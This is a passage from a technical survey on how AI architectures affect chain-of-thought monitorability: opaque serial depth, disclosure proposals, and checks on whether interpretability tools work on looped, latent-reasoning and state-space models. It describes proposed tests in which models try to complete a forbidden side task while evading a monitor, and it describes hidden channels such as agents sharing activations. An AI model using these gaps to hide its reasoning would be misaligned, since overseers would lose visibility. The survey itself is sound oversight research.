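In a transformer with $L$ layers, a hidden path has at most about $L$ moves, because each move goes up a layer and only a token can carry a result back to the bottom. In a recurrent network, each layer also passes its state to the next position, so a path across $T$ positions can have up to about $L + T$ moves. Continuous thought also lets the path return from the top layer to the bottom without a token, which raises the maximum to roughly $L \times T$. With 50 layers and 10,000 positions, the longest path has roughly 50 moves in the transformer, 10,050 in the recurrent network and 500,000 in the continuous-thought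 model.

Persistent memory can hide even more reasoning if it stores activations. The model can read an entry, work on it and write it back, so the hidden computation behind that entry can grow with each use. Memory stored as readable text does not have this effect.

State-space models show why the minimum over circuits is useful. Mamba normally updates its store one token at a time, but a circuit can compute the same result in far fewer sequential steps because the update is linear. Applying $s \mapsto A_1 s + b_1$ and then $s \mapsto A_2 s + b_2$ gives $s \mapsto A_2A_1 s + (A_2b_1 + b_2)$, which is another update of the same form. A circuit can therefore merge the updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, covering 10,000 tokens in about 14 rounds. This makes Mamba only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

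### Redwood Research's stricter version

All of these results depend on which nodes the inspector marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user and suggest two guides. One is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone. The other is whether training mainly pushed the node to imitate human text or look good to human judges, rather than just to be useful to later parts of the network.

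In work first published in September, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the second guide into a fixed rule. A node counts as a bottleneck only if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- The node can output only tokens that acquired their meaning in that pretraining, apart from a few markers with an assigned meaning, such as the end of a text.
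- The developer has not altered the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

They also state that these conditions rule out sending gradients back through the node during training. Training uses gradients to adjust each part of a network to improve the final result, so a node that receives them from later layers can drift towards whatever code is useful to those layers. The team calls nodes that meet the conditions "natural-language-rooted" and the depth between them NLS depth.

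An inspector can check all of this from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment settings, so a developer can know a model's NLS depth before paying to train it. Testing what the model can do without writing requires the finished model, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to draw the ability out.

Under this rule, the activations that Coconut feeds back to its first layer do not count as readable, because they can take values that no token has and training sends gradients through them. If a Coconut-style model takes 1,000 continuous steps, its NLS depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass. For a looped transformer, the depth of one loop is multiplied by the number of loops.

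The full-bandwidth transformer is a less obvious case, because it does write a token at every step. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, form the next input as

$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the top-layer activation from the previous position, $e_t$ represents the sampled token, $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The activation supplies the content, and the token only scales it. The tokens may well qualify as readable, but a path through $h$ bypasses every one of them, so the NLS depth grows with the length of the text.

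This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' statement that their feedback does not increase the serial depth of decoding. Writing $T$ tokens takes about $T$ times $L$ layers of sequential work with or without the feedback, but in a standard transformer any path that long has to pass through the text. Other developers have a reason to try the feedback, because it adds less than 1% to the computation per token and the one-billion-parameter models that used it matched or approached standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much data.

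A text diffusion model has a low NLS depth if it passes only tokens from one draft to the next, and a high one if it also passes activations. Sheffield and colleagues put DiffusionGemma, Google's open diffusion model, in the high group, although *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds for the model and studies how much of its hidden state people can interpret.

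### Open models so far

NLS depth also uses more powerful gates. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have up to $10^{26}$ of them. One gate can then do a multiplication, an addition and a ReLU together. For a standard transformer that reads $S$ tokens and has lists of length $d$, this gives roughly

$$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17),$$

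where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B the formula gives 1,976, and a detailed calculation gives 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 above. The model is the same, so the gap reflects the accounting. A depth figure means little without the method behind it, and the team recommends stating it as a multiple of the depth of a known open model, worked out in the same way.

Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-weight model with a written chain of thought has an NLS depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training compute keeps rising fivefold a year, this trend implies that depth will grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Running a transformer's layers twice would double its depth at once. A model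 the size of Gemma 3 1B that took 1,000 continuous steps would reach a depth of nearly 2 million, more than 100 times that of the deepest open model.

Two models depart from the trend. Kimi-K3 uses a relative of Mamba's recurrence that adds more depth, which the team considers a real but modest concern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extra depth is harmless. Each of its 61 layers runs a repetitive normalisation twice, adding 100 steps each time, for a total of 12,200. The normalisation handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it cannot be used for planning. The team treats the result as a flaw in its definition of depth. An inspector should therefore ask for both the total depth and a breakdown of its sources.

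### What Redwood Research wants developers to disclose

Outsiders cannot do any of these calculations for closed models. Stanford CRFM's 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes architecture.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) asks companies to report the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across their "near-frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. This includes internal prototypes, because a design that resists monitoring is easier to drop at that stage and outside researchers would otherwise learn about new designs too late. A third party would verify the figures but would not have to see the architecture.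 Staff interviews and a whistleblower channel might be enough.

Companies would also share evidence about monitorability, for example every six months, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. In one suggested test, a model works on an ordinary task while trying to complete a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing. Testers would first simply instruct the model to evade the monitor, then optimise the prompt, then fine-tune the model to evade. Finally, each company would publish a policy stating which designs it regards as risky, what evidence would clear one, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

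Verification by interview looks like the weak point. Interviews could expose a figure that staff know to be false, but an interviewer who has not seen the design is unlikely to find an honest mistake in a long calculation. A developer could reduce that risk by running the public calculator on its own code while the third party watches, and disclosing only the total and its main components. Redwood Research acknowledges a different gap, which is that agents that share parts of their stored activations could communicate in a form nobody can read while adding very little depth.

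### Where the measure can mislead

Opaque serial depth doesn't measure how much a model computes in parallel. A shallow model can evaluate thousands of possibilities at once, and some harmful acts need no long chain of reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the largest amount of computation that any group of models can do without passing through readable tokens. A thousand agents exchanging activations might have only slightly more serial depth than one agent with a hidden loop, but they could do about a thousand times as much hidden computation.

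Opaque depth also doesn't predict how well a model uses the steps it has. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and colleagues) projects that, on current trends, models could do reasoning that would take a human 25 minutes without a chain of thought by 2030, even if developers never adopt latent reasoning. Some models, by contrast, have a lot of opaque depth but make little use of it. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that on logical reasoning tasks, models trained to think in activations almost always reached the same answers when they skipped the latent steps.

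A per-token figure can also miss depth that builds up across tokens. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, describes how this could happen in a looped model. Suppose a model loops ten times per token but saves memory by keeping only five slots per token in its cache of earlier activations. Loop 6 then overwrites the slot that loop 1 used, so the next token's first loop reads the result of the previous token's sixth. Each token can continue the previous token's computation, and the hidden path lengthens with the text, even if the tokens are filler. An inspector of a looped model therefore needs to know both the number of loops and how the cache works.

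MBaert also gave OpenAI models long chains of arithmetic to solve with no written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had a 50% success rate on chains about four times as long as those on which the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached that rate, and seven times as long as those for GPT-4. Astra still had a roughly threefold lead on new versions of the task that ruled out the most obvious statistical tricks. OpenAI puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Either that figure leaves out something like cache sharing, for which there is no direct evidence, or models of similar depth differ greatly in how well they use it.

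Which nodes count as readable can change the result by orders of magnitude. Some models feed back a weighted blend of several likely tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blend as readable because it still consists of tokens and the training is unchanged, but Sheffield and colleagues don't, because pretraining did not include such blends. For a chain of 1,000 blended tokens, the two approaches give results that differ by a factor of about 1,000.

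Experiments could narrow this disagreement. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that where latent steps mattered, researchers could recover the correct written reasoning from them in up to 65–93% of correctly answered cases, depending on the setting, which is high for a supposedly opaque channel. But without the correct reasoning to compare against, recovery worked for only a minority of wrong answers. Inspectors care more about a model's errors and misbehaviour than its correct answers, so the stricter classification is the safer default.

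Text that meets Redwood's conditions may still be useless to a reader. If reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into private shorthand, its tokens remain natural-language-rooted and the NLS depth does not change. Redwood accepted this limitation to get a measure that is available before training. It weakly opposes also requiring the text to stay legible, because developers might then train the chain of thought to look like clean English while it became a less faithful record of the model's reasoning.

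A paraphrasing test can fill part of the gap once the model exists. The tester rewords the chain of thought without changing its meaning and checks whether performance drops. A drop suggests that the model relied on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, although rewording can also lower performance when nothing is hidden, for example by removing expressions of doubt. Even a faithful text may record results without the reasoning behind them. If a diffusion model's answer changes from 8 in one draft to 7 in the next, the reader can see the change but not the reason for it.

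### Design changes for a model with high depth

The most direct remedy is to shorten the hidden path. In a looped model, the developer can do this by running fewer loops and giving each loop its own cache slots. A limit that applies only in deployment is easy to reverse. The LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that a company could train a model to use many loops, release it with few, and raise the number as soon as it faces competitive pressure. Inspectors should calculate depth at the largest loop count used in training and treat any later increase in the loop count as a new system.

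Developers can also add capacity without adding layers. A mixture-of-experts model contains many feedforward networks and uses only a few for each token. Using the same calculator for both models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion parameters in use per token and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The comparison is imperfect because the mixture model has 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and they evaluated it on much shorter texts. But most of the difference comes from the number of layers, which the extra experts make it possible to reduce.

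The developer might make a continuous-thought model write a sentence after every ten latent steps. This alone would not interrupt the latent reasoning, because later positions could still attend to the cached activations of those steps and continue from them. The developer would also have to delete the activations, so that only the sentence remained. Long-term memory and messages between agents should likewise contain only text.

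Another approach keeps the latent steps but trains them to be translatable into text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a method that trains a decoder together with the model and matches each latent state to a written reasoning step. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports a model whose latent thoughts pass through a fixed decoder into text. The decoded text contained every correct intermediate result, in order, on about half of the questions, a higher share than for any comparison model. When the researchers changed one intermediate value in a question, the decoded thoughts usually showed the new value, and the model's answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in the other models.

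This is useful evidence for a monitor, but a monitor that fails to give a complete account on half of the questions cannot replace a bottleneck. These latent thoughts also would not lower the NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues rule out even a model that translates its activations into ordinary words and back at every step, if training rewards words that reconstruct the activations. Such training could turn the words into an arbitrary code that only looks like English.

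**Concept bottlenecks** go further and make human-readable categories part of the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. They first had software label more than a trillion tokens of training text from a library of over 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad topics to features such as a formal tone. Just before the output layer, the model replaces its final activation $h$ with the sum

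$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

The term $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of learned directions for the named concepts, $\hat u$ is a similar sum for a much larger set of unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so an inspector can split each candidate token's score exactly into contributions from individual concepts and from $\varepsilon$. Developers can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

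The added module appears to create little overhead and reduce performance only slightly. It makes up 4% of the parameters, and the performance loss did not grow across a thousandfold range of training compute. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

The bottleneck sits after all the transformer layers, so an inspector can see which concepts fed into a token but not the reasoning steps that produced them. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable. Information can also reach the output through $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$. The paper's measure of how much of a prediction passes through concepts includes unnamed concepts, so a high score does not mean that people can read most of what contributed to the prediction. A named concept can also encode information that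 its name does not suggest. In the paper's example of this "leakage", a direction labelled "sports" also encodes gender.

A bottleneck in this position leaves opaque serial depth essentially unchanged. To reduce it, a developer would have to place the bottleneck on the feedback route of a looped or continuous-thought model and let only the named concepts through. Madsen and colleagues did not test such a design, and it might lose much of the performance that makes latent feedback attractive. The design would still fail Redwood's rule, because the concept weights are not tokens and training sends gradients through them. It could meet the looser definition if people could answer questions about the model's reasoning from the concept weights alone.

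## Checking that interpretability tools still work on the new architecture

Opaque serial depth measures how much reasoning could stay hidden in a model, but inspectors need other tools to read that reasoning. Researchers developed most of these tools on standard transformers. On a new architecture, a tool can fail unnoticed because it still produces words, scores or labelled features even when these no longer reflect what the model computes. Inspectors therefore have to test each tool on the new model before they rely on its results, especially when a search finds nothing.

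### How three common tools work

The **logit lens** translates activations into words. In its last step a transformer normalises the top-layer activation and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The lens applies the same step to an activation $h$ from an earlier layer:

$$z = \text{Norm}(h)\,W_U.$$

The highest-scoring tokens in $z$ are those the model would be most likely to output if it stopped there. This interpretation makes sense in a standard transformer because every layer adds its result to the list it received, so the layers share roughly the same coordinates. The lens often shows a rough prediction in the early layers that later layers gradually refine.

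**Activation patching** tests whether the model uses an activation. An inspector runs the model on one prompt (the clean run) and on a similar prompt with a different answer (the corrupted run). The inspector then repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation with its value from the clean run. If the clean answer comes back, information at that place affects the answer. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, measure the effect as

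$$1 - \frac{\text{KL}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}})}{\text{KL}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{corrupted}})},$$

where each $P$ is a set of next-token probabilities and KL measures how far apart two such sets are. If a patch cuts the gap from 2.0 to 0.5, the effect is 0.75. A score of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative score means that the patch made things worse.

A **sparse autoencoder** breaks an activation $x$ into features. It relies on the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has numbers, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. The autoencoder computes

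$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $f$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary of directions. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $x$, the second penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

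Each new design gives reasons to doubt these tools:

| Tool | What it relies on | Recurrent depth | Continuous thought | State-space model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Every layer uses roughly the top layer's coordinates | A looped layer's output must also suit the next loop | The top activation becomes the next input and need not resemble a word | The store inside each layer has its own coordinates |
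| Activation patching | The information passes through the patched place and few others | The model may receive the question again in every loop | Every latent step can look back at the prompt | One store mixes information from all earlier tokens |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few fixed directions describe each activation | Directions may change between loops | Latent activations may differ from any that text produces | A dictionary for activations between layers does not cover the store |

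Only tests can show which of these doubts matter. The study of DiffusionGemma examines a question about the logit lens that is specific to text diffusion.

### Recurrent depth: two lenses on Huginn

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025, loops its middle four layers. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu, Yang and colleagues ran it for 16 loops on small problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. They told the model to give only the final answer, so any intermediate result had to stay in its activations.

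They compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which first passes the activation through Huginn's own final layers, $C$:

$$z = \text{Norm}\big(C(\text{Norm}(h))\big)\,W_U.$$

On 100 questions, the researchers counted how many of the five top-scoring tokens at each layer could begin a whole number. With the logit lens, a large share of the tokens from the first three looped layers were numeric, but almost none from the fourth were. With the coda lens, nearly all the tokens from the fourth layer were numeric, but almost none from the first two were. In one example, the same fourth-layer activation gave "unity", "friendships" and "impulse" through the logit lens, and 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 through the coda lens.

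Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output looks different because it feeds both the next loop and the final layers. An inspector using only the logit lens might have concluded that this layer held no information about the arithmetic. The coda lens can also mislead, because it contains two full layers, which may have computed a number that $h$ did not yet contain.

The team then looked for step-by-step reasoning in 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should favour 6 before 7. Instead, both tokens rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer ahead. In most examples the two swapped order around the sixth loop, and the team left this for later work. The team also restricted the test to the layers whose readings best matched the final prediction,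 which may have biased the results toward the final answer.

There may have been little reasoning to find. Huginn got only 19% of the small arithmetic problems right. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, its accuracy without written steps rose only from 3.1% at four loops to 4.9% at 32, then stopped improving. With written steps, it reached 24.9% under strict scoring. The improvement in Huginn's maths scores from extra loops may therefore depend on the model writing out its steps as well. A lens cannot find a process that the model lacks, so a fair test needs a task on which the loops clearly help.

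### Continuous thought: the same patterns without the mechanism

Researchers had attributed two kinds of hidden reasoning to continuous-thought models. Coconut's latent steps seemed to explore several paths through a problem at once, and CODI's seemed to hold intermediate results. The evidence for both was largely patterns in decoded activations. Aswal and colleagues asked whether the same patterns appear in models that lack the proposed mechanism.

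They trained versions of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, separately on two tasks. One was a graph task in which the model follows links such as "every A is a B" to reach the right category, and the other was arithmetic word problems. The latent models took six latent steps. The controls were:

- a "pause" model, which went through Coconut's training stages but had learned placeholder tokens where Coconut feeds its activations back in;
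- a perturbed Coconut, which kept the feedback but drew 30% of its training from other stages;
- a GPT-2 that had learned to write out its reasoning;
- an ordinary pretrained GPT-2 with no training on either task.

To examine the search pattern, the team measured how much probability each model assigned to the candidate nodes at each depth of the graph. In Coconut, probability moved towards the nodes that lead to the target over the latent steps. The pause model showed the same pattern without feedback. The perturbed Coconut had the feedback but showed the reverse, with probability starting high at shallow depths and falling as depth increased. The pattern therefore seems to come more from the order of training than from the latent feedback. The pause model also matched Coconut when the team repeated the test on Llama-3.2-1B, a larger and newer model.

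To examine the scratchpad pattern, researchers applied the logit lens to the latent steps and compared the decoded values with the known intermediate values. They matched more often in the pause model than in CODI. Even the GPT-2 model that had learned only written reasoning showed a similar alternation between steps. CODI's alternation disappeared on Llama.

The ordinary GPT-2 showed almost none of either pattern. But when the team inserted thought positions into its input, the position just before the answer attended substantially to them. This model had never learned to use such positions, so heavy attention to a latent step is poor evidence that the step does any reasoning.

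The team removed the models' latent steps at test time to find out whether the models needed them. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the GPT-2 versions.

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Perturbed Coconut | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Pause model | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
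| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Coconut's apparent search thus shows up on a task that it solves just as well without latent steps. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* supports this with models trained on identical data, which could answer immediately, through written reasoning or through latent steps. On two logic tasks, Coconut's latent steps gave no advantage over an immediate answer, and CODI's results for these two methods differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

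A model might use its latent steps even if it can reach the answer without them, and patching helps check whether it does. On the graph task, restoring the latent steps recovered none of the clean answer, while restoring the prompt recovered most of it. On arithmetic, restoring single steps had small effects, but restoring all six together gave the strongest recovery in Coconut, the perturbed Coconut and CODI. Patching only one step at a time would therefore have underestimated the steps' effect.

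Removal and patching can also give conflicting results. In the Llama version of Coconut, removing the latent steps cut arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%, yet patching all of them had a negligible effect. This is possibly because removal gives the model an unfamiliar input format, which can lower accuracy even if the missing steps carried little information.

Aswal and colleagues also amplified, by up to 100 times, the directions in the latent steps to which the answer was most sensitive. On the graph task, this changed the answers of Coconut and the pause model significantly more often than amplifying random directions did, so the steps can influence an answer that doesn't depend on them. On arithmetic, random directions changed answers about as often. Without that comparison, the changes on arithmetic could have been mistaken for an effect specific to the sensitive directions.

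These models are small and use only six latent steps, and larger systems may behave differently. But the pause model is a strong counterexample to the claim that a readable pattern proves a model is reasoning through latent feedback.

### What readable latent steps do support

The logit lens still finds real information in latent reasoning models. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* recovered correct arithmetic solutions by looking for them among the ten top-scoring tokens at each latent step. To check that this method would not find just any solution, it also looked for five solutions taken from other problems of the same length. The one found most often turned up in only 2–8% of cases, compared with 65–93% for the correct solutions.

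This control uses unrelated solutions to test whether the intermediate results are in the activations. A result can pass that test and still fail the comparison with the pause model, which tests whether latent feedback put them there.

The same study then changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded intermediate result changed as arithmetic requires. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the study could verify a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three such changes had to work at each step, and for 67% when all three had to. The rate was up to 49 percentage points lower in the Llama version. The study adds that both methods train on written solutions, which may be why the latent steps resemble words. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might encode its steps very differently, and the lens could miss them.

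Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, gave CODI a task where every intermediate value is known. The model, a small transformer with three layers, receives numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and computes

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

For inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value $s_2$ is 13 and the answer is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which becomes 16 after subtracting 50. The logit lens could read $s_2$ at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and a linear probe read it with near certainty.

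Patching gave different results. The researchers corrupted the second input and restored activations from the clean run. Restoring them at the marker that opens the latent phase recovered up to 100% of the lost accuracy, compared with about 80% at the first latent step and about 70% at the second. Restoring them at later steps recovered nothing, although the value could still be read there.

The later steps may still play a part. When the researchers blocked the answer position from attending to all but one of the latent positions and their markers, any one of the first four steps could supply most of the accuracy. A patch at the third step leaves corrupted values at the earlier steps, and the answer position can still read them. A single patch may therefore recover nothing because the information also reaches the answer by other routes.

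The readings also deteriorated on longer problems, and with four or more operations, only the last one or two intermediate values remained readable. When the researchers replaced the modulus 50 with prime numbers, accuracy fell and the signal weakened or vanished. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much earlier information the model must retain. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so earlier differences often stop mattering, whereas multiplying by any nonzero number modulo a prime preserves them all. Success on short exercises therefore does not establish that a lens can follow the long computations for which a developer would adopt latent reasoning.

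Larger models also show a gap between what researchers can read and what the model needs. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied continuous-thought models of up to eight billion parameters. Removing all of the latent steps changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting the steps from one problem to another changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for written reasoning. Small edits aimed at the correct answer changed 21.5–24.1%, so the steps can steer the model. The paper describes the steps as faithful encodings of written reasoning, but showing that they can steer the model is much weaker than showing that they contain its reasoning.

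### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it rebuilds activations and how easily a language model can explain its features. The language model reads text that activates a feature, writes an explanation, and uses that explanation to predict where the feature is active in other text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sparse autoencoder scores well only if the model it is applied to has learned something.

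Researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models, which are open transformers, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of matching mean and variance. The explanation scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, though the gap was wider in the small models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. High scores can therefore reflect patterns in the text that even a random network preserves.

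One simple measure, the range of tokens a feature responds to, did separate the trained models from the random networks. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues suggest that this reflects more abstract features, although the range of tokens is only an indirect measure of abstraction.

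In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) introduced randomness into the autoencoders instead of the model being studied. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but either fixed some parts at random values or kept the dictionary directions close to their random starting points. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On targeted edits using their features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

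In the version with directions close to random, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. It can still reach 0.6 with a real feature orthogonal to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Such an autoencoder may therefore have learned something useful, but the result shows that a good score cannot establish that the dictionary contains the model's own features.

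Artificial data makes the problem clearer because the true features are known. The team built activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss the rare features an inspector is often looking for, such as a state that occurs only when the model sees a chance to evade oversight.

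### Mamba and Pythia

The lack of a random baseline is a serious weakness in the evidence on state-space models. Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared features from Mamba-130m with features from Pythia-70m, taken from the middle of each model. Both models read the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature, the researchers found the Pythia feature with the highest overlap,

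$$J = \frac{\text{tokens on which both features are active}}{\text{tokens on which at least one is active}}.$$

They counted a pair as aligned if $J$ exceeded 0.35. By that standard, 12,285 of 12,288 Mamba features (99.98%) had a counterpart. They suggest that interpretability methods for transformers are likely to carry over to state-space models.

The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. The best overlaps ranged only from 0.234 to 0.412, and the researchers chose the threshold after seeing this range. If two equally common features have an overlap of 0.35, each is active on only about 52% of the tokens that activate the other. The dictionaries also differed in size, and the 32,768 features in Pythia's gave each Mamba feature many chances of a good match.

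The best matches for thousands of supposedly different concepts also fall in an oddly narrow band, from 0.35 to 0.41. A few features that are active on almost every token could produce this. If one Pythia feature were active on every token, its overlap with any Mamba feature would equal the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature is active. Comparing random pairs would help test this explanation, but Nagaraj and colleagues leave that to future work.

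They also report that one of the few unaligned Mamba features responded to web addresses, hyphens and foreign capital letters, while its closest Pythia match responded only to line breaks after times in tables. They suspect that Mamba's limited storage forces unrelated things to share a feature, but acknowledge that Mamba's smaller dictionary could have the same effect.

For an inspection, the study's larger limitation is that it took activations from between Mamba's layers, where Mamba most resembles a transformer, and did not examine the recurrent state that carries information from token to token. Even a perfect match would not show that sparse autoencoders work on that state.

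### Carrying tools from one model to another

Rebuilding every tool for every model is expensive, so inspectors would like to reuse the ones they have. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this on 110 ordered pairs of standard transformers from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, using unlabelled prompts. They then sent a direction found in the source model through the map and compared its effect $E$ with that of the target model's own direction:

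$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the result with no intervention.

One of the directions makes a model refuse requests. A map fitted to 5,400 ordinary questions carried over 54% of that direction's effect, and adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's data raised this to 102%. A map fitted only to school maths carried over 2%, and control directions carried over at most 1%. For a direction that picks correct answers to science questions, the share carried over rose from 16% to 88% once the map's data included the same kind of questions and answers.

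A map can carry a direction only if its training prompts vary along that direction, and ordinary questions vary little in how harmful they are. The team's coverage score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much of a direction the prompts span. Runs scoring at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the refusal effect on average, and runs scoring below 0.8 recovered 4%.

Usama and Chang (2026) are less hopeful in *Convergence Without Understanding*, where they infer that findings about how models process input should carry over from one model to another, but findings about late-layer reasoning are unlikely to. They compared 14 standard transformers on 800 reasoning problems, using a score that is high when two models arrange the same inputs in similar ways. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The average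 similarity was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

Probes trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly were right 66% of the time when applied to other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probes relied on changed only 1.5–5.5% of answers.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Armstrong and colleagues also find high similarity between models at middle depth (0.84). Their tools work at half or three-quarters of a model's depth, and their tool for correct answers compares candidate answers, whereas Usama and Chang predict whether the model will succeed. Models can also share a few directions even when the similarity score for their whole activations is low. Usama and Chang did not test whether late-layer tools fail when transferred between models, and Armstrong and colleagues did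 not test sparse autoencoder features or circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a computation.

The two studies do disagree about how much weight to give similarity between models. Usama and Chang found that models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high score can come from a shared architecture. The successful transfer of refusal directions is better evidence, because those directions changed the target model's behavior. But neither study included a looped, continuous-thought or state-space model. An inspector can use a direction from a standard transformer as a first guess in a new design, but has to test it there as if it were new. In a looped model, the inspector would also have to choose which loop to map it to, without guidance from either study.

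### A procedure for accepting or rejecting a tool

The order below puts checks that need few resources and can end the process early before checks that need more. The same order applies to trained probes, including probes for misaligned reasoning.

1. **Name the claim and the places to record.** State whether the tool should show that a property is readable, used or not found. List every loop, latent step or store that could carry it. Reject the tool for any channel that it cannot read.

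2. **Find a task that needs the new mechanism.** Use problems with known intermediate results, some of them as long as the system's real work. Remove the loops or latent steps. If accuracy barely falls, choose another task, because a search for hidden steps has no clear target on this one.

3. **Try the tool on a comparable standard transformer.** If it fails there too, suspect the set-up. If it works there and fails on the new model, suspect the architecture.

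4. **Choose the settings on one set of data and test them on another.** Try at least two ways of decoding at each recording point, then fix the choice. In Huginn, this would mean using the logit lens on the first three looped layers and the coda lens on the fourth.

5. **Run the controls.** Apply the tool to the same architecture with random weights. If it scores as well there, reject the score as evidence of anything the model has learned. Then apply it to a matched model without the loops or latent feedback. If the result is the same, the reading may be real, but do not credit the new mechanism. Finally, randomise the tool itself. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each autoencoder, so this is affordable at least for small models.

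6. **Intervene before claiming that the model uses the information.** Remove it, then patch it at single places and at all places together. Compare the results with random changes of the same size. If removal and patching disagree, record the question as unresolved.

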